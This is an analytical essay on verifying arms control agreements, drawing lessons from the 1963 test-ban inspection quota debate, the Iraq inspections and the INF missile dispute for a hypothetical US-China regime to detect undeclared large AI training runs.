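In the test-ban talks of early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections of suspicious tremors a year, and the United States and Britain asked for seven. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) shows that the Western number was flexible. The Americans had earlier wanted 20, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. Later they treated 8 to 10 inspections as sufficient to deter cheating, and President Kennedy would have considered 6 or even 5 if the Soviets had agreed on how to carry them out.

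Science could show what each number would achieve. If inspectors picked tremors at random from 100, their chances of visiting at least one hidden test would be:

| Inspections a year | One hidden test | Ten hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 3% | 27% |
| **7** | 7% | 53% |
| **20** | 20% | 90% |

Real inspectors would have done better, because they would have chosen the most suspicious tremors. But the table doesn't show at what point a treaty becomes safe. Someone had to decide whether a 27 per cent chance of exposure would deter a Soviet leader, and how much harm a few undetected tests would do.

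Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, more or less admitted this in a letter to Khrushchev, which the Department of State (1963) cabled to Moscow on 15 April. They wrote that the gap between three and seven showed "the effects of two different lines of reasoning", and suggested a quota covering several years, which inspectors could use more flexibly. Khrushchev wanted to settle the number first, thinking the rest would then be easy, while the Western leaders wanted to start with the inspection procedures.

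Both sides had motives unrelated to seismology. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing to stay ahead. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara saw some risk in the American position on inspections but thought the country would be in more danger without a treaty. It was sensible to compare the risks of a treaty with the risks of having none, since no inspection system provides perfect knowledge.

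The political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied this pattern in her dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990). She found that states agree on verification when the key players want the accord and believe that a workable system will not burden them too much. Players who do not want the accord make the practical difficulties worse to block it.

*Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (Gallagher, 2019) traces how the American standard for verification changed with the people in charge. In the first decade of the Cold War, opponents of any deal demanded "foolproof" verification. Thomas Schelling and other strategists of the 1960s settled for "adequate" verification, which would reveal militarily significant violations in time to prevent damage to national security. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, arguing that even low-level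 cheating could give the Soviets an advantage. Yet Paul Nitze, who served under Reagan, defined effective verification as detecting cheating in time to act before it brings a strategic advantage (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). This is nearly the earlier definition of "adequate", and the real disagreement was over how much cheating would matter.

Technical facts do limit the choice. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Both sides of the test ban debate used real physics, but Daley describes how opponents assumed the conditions most favorable to cheating, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way and the consequences of being caught. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later testing negotiations, accuses opponents of misrepresenting uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal flaw.

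An AI arrangement would need a similar decision. The United States and China might ask for a 90 per cent chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10^26 operations within two weeks, with no more than two false alarms a year at any site. Engineers could tell them whether the equipment meets that standard, but the two governments would have to decide whether missing a run half that size would be tolerable. Daley suggests testing objections under threat models both sides have accepted in advance, with disclosed funding and independent replication, so that critics cannot invent a new loophole each time agreement comes close.

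### From a query to a response

Schelling and his co-author Morton Halperin saw a compliance dispute as a continuation of the negotiations, in which the parties work out what a rule means, whether someone has broken it and how to repair the damage. This view suits an arrangement without a cap, where a breach is usually a failure to share information.

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to announce large training runs in advance, as in Daley's reference case. An imaginary data centre near Chengdu has the computing power of 32,000 H100s, and China has declared that the centre serves customers. On 1 March 2027, its power use jumps from 40 to 90 per cent of capacity, although nobody has announced a run. If a training run has begun, the chips could complete 10^26 operations in 90 days, by 29 May.

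The table shows how two versions of the same procedure handle this rise. One uses monthly power readings and allows about two weeks for most steps, while the other uses daily readings and has deadlines of a few days.

| Step | What happens | Monthly readings | Daily readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | The joint office notices the mismatch | 2 April (day 33) | 3 March (day 3) |
| **Query** | It asks China privately what changed | 5 April (day 36) | 4 March (day 4) |
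| **Explanation** | China replies in writing | 19 April (day 50) | 6 March (day 6) |
| **Managed access** | Inspectors visit under agreed limits | 3 May (day 64) | 11 March (day 11) |
| **Joint technical review** | Experts from both countries finish examining the evidence | 17 May (day 78) | 18 March (day 18) |
| **Report** | The office states its findings and how sure it is | 21 May (day 82) | 22 March (day 22) |
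| **Graduated response** | The governments decide what to do | 28 May (day 89) | 25 March (day 25) |

**Query and explanation.** In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues also put a simple request for clarification first, because it can resolve some cases with little effort. China might reply that a shopping company had moved its AI assistant to the site. The reply barely changes the odds, since a state hiding a run would also offer an innocent reason. It is useful because it gives inspectors details to check, such as a contract, a starting date and a flow of customers' requests into the building.

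**Managed access.** The parties should decide beforehand what entitles inspectors to a visit, for example an unexplained rise of 25 percentage points that lasts two days. The office can then ask for access without accusing anyone. An Uppsala University analysis of past arms control agreements (2026) concludes that such triggers and the depth of access determine whether verification can work. In Chengdu, the inspectors could measure the traffic on the outside cables and rerun a sample of the declared work. Harack and colleagues suggest starting with automated checks and bringing in human assessors if something seems wrong.

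If the visit has the same error rates as the power meter and does not rely on it, a clean result brings the chance of cheating back to 5 per cent, and a bad result raises it to 81 per cent.

A joint technical review gives experts time to look for innocent explanations, such as faulty meters or new cooling equipment. They may still disagree, so their report should set out the agreed facts, then each side's interpretation and its estimate of the chance of a breach.

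**Graduated response.** The mildest remedy is for China to make a late declaration of the run and open the rest of it to monitoring. If China refuses, the United States could ask for more frequent checks at the company's other sites. Daley also mentions suspending reciprocal market access. Baker and colleagues would allow partial penalties for doubtful cases, to discourage a state from building up a serious violation out of several ambiguous ones. If five unrelated alarms each have a 32 per cent chance of being real, there is an 85 per cent chance that at least one is.

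### When the finding comes too late

With monthly readings, the governments choose their response one day before the training run ends. The developer can then copy the model's 810 gigabytes of weights to another site in about 11 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. The United States still knows from the finding to expect a stronger Chinese model and to check future declarations more closely. But the finding comes too late for the United States to prepare while the model is in training, which was the point of requiring notice.

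With daily readings, the response comes when the run is 28 per cent complete. Even this timetable is too slow for a developer with more chips. A developer with three times as many would finish on 30 March, five days after the response. A tenth of OpenAI's chips could complete a run in 17 days, before the joint review ended. Every step also lengthens the delay in the repeated game of restraint and racing.

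More frequent measurement helps only up to a point. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of checking rises roughly in proportion to its frequency, and that saving a few hours is of little use if officials need days to deliberate. In the Chengdu example, moving from monthly to daily readings raises the alarm 30 days earlier. Hourly readings could save at most two more days. The remaining 22 days are spent on letters, travel and argument, so the parties would gain more by keeping inspectors with valid visas near the largest sites.

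Harack and colleagues distinguish between when a developer does something, when it commits to a record of it, when the other side checks the record, and when anyone enforces the rule. The checking side would like these close together, but the developer may prefer a delay because a record of its methods is less sensitive a few months later.

A precautionary pause would relieve the pressure, but Baker and colleagues reserve it for extreme cases because it is expensive. At $2 an hour for each H100, a rental price they use in another calculation, stopping the Chengdu site would cost about $1.5 million a day. A pause from the query to the response would cost $32 million, with a 68 per cent chance that the site's operators had been honest. Pausing only after a bad result from the visit would be more reasonable. It would cost about $21 million, and the run would have completed only 12 per cent of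 its work by then.

Harack and colleagues discuss a more drastic solution, in which the finished model stays encrypted until it has passed the checks. The developer cannot use or copy it before then, so it has good reason to resolve any dispute quickly. But the hardware would need a lot of development, and few governments would let a rival hold the key to their best model.

### When monitoring works and trust does not follow

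UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 and left on 18 March 2003, after more than 700 inspections. In one dispute they went through most of the steps above. American officials believed that Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected sites, studied documents, and reported on 7 March that it had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything other than rockets, and no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

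Prior beliefs explain part of this. An official who was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had the weapons, and assumed the error rates used earlier, should have dropped to 50 per cent after a clean report. But an official who thought Iraq hid weapons so well that inspectors would find them only 30 per cent of the time would still be 88 per cent sure. Iraq could not easily disprove this view, because its records did not account for all the chemical and biological agents it had once made. As SIPRI's study points out, evidence can prove a breach but never complete compliance.

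Washington also wanted Saddam Hussein gone, whatever the inspectors found. The Security Council had threatened "serious consequences" without settling who would decide when they were warranted. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said his team needed months more. No agreement specified how much evidence would oblige the United States to wait.

Inspectors in Iraq reported reassuring findings, but war still followed. In the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, the United States found a breach but could not get Russia to correct it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. US intelligence concluded that Russia had tested the 9M729 over long distances from a fixed launcher and over shorter ones from a mobile launcher, and that these tests together gave it a banned weapon. Baker (2023)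 counts work on a banned type of missile among the violations that nuclear monitoring detected.

The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014. Russia denied that such a missile existed until American officials named it in late 2017, then said that it flew less than 500 kilometres. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so nobody had the right to inspect the missile. The treaty's joint commission met twice about the dispute without resolving it. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher, but American officials stayed away because a stationary display could not establish the missile's range. The United States left the treaty that August, six years after first raising the matter and well after Russia had deployed the missile.

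This was a failure of the later steps. Much of the American evidence was secret, Russia had its own complaints about American launchers in Romania, and neither government had to accept a joint review. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) had cited Patricia Lewis's observation that verification has historically worked much better than enforcement. A right to visit would have helped in the missile case, but it could not have made Russia give up a weapon it wanted, and an AI office would have the same weakness.

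Handling possible violations discreetly has worked where both sides wanted to keep a treaty. After 1963, underground tests sometimes vented radioactive material, and the State Department considered some Soviet leaks "technical violations" of the test ban. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both superpowers public criticism. American tests leaked too, and the Baneberry test of 1970 sent up a radioactive cloud about 2,400 metres high. Each government knew that an accusation would invite one in return. The drawback was that the public heard little about leaks that could affect them.

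### Testing the instruments before the treaty

The 90 and 10 per cent in the opening example are invented, and nobody has measured the real figures for AI monitoring against a state that is trying to cheat. Seismologists once lacked the same kind of figures for detecting nuclear tests, and they worked out many of them before governments were ready to negotiate a complete test ban. In 1976 an international disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both Cold War blocs. The group kept working through the 1980s, when there were no negotiations on a complete ban.

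The group designed a system for exchanging seismic data and ran three trials of it. In the first, in 1984, stations in dozens of countries sent summary measurements to experimental data centres. The second, in 1991, added detailed recordings of the ground's movement. The third began in 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and served as a prototype of the treaty's monitoring network. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 with a list of 170 seismic stations. It has never entered into force, but its network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, which yielded less than a kiloton.

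The group's work let negotiators argue from shared results about what a network would detect. It did not create the political will for a treaty, which came only after the Cold War. Daley treats the work as evidence that joint testing can precede agreement, but as an imperfect model because it took two decades and relied on an existing system of arms control talks. Daley wants AI trials to run in short cycles that engineers can revise, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

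Week-long trials on single racks, some with a hidden training run and others with only declared work, could provide the missing error rates. If the monitors raised no false alarms in 29 trials without hidden runs, both governments could be 95 per cent confident that the weekly false-alarm rate was below about 10 per cent under those conditions. Ten racks in each country could complete that many trials, and a similar number with hidden runs, in about three weeks.
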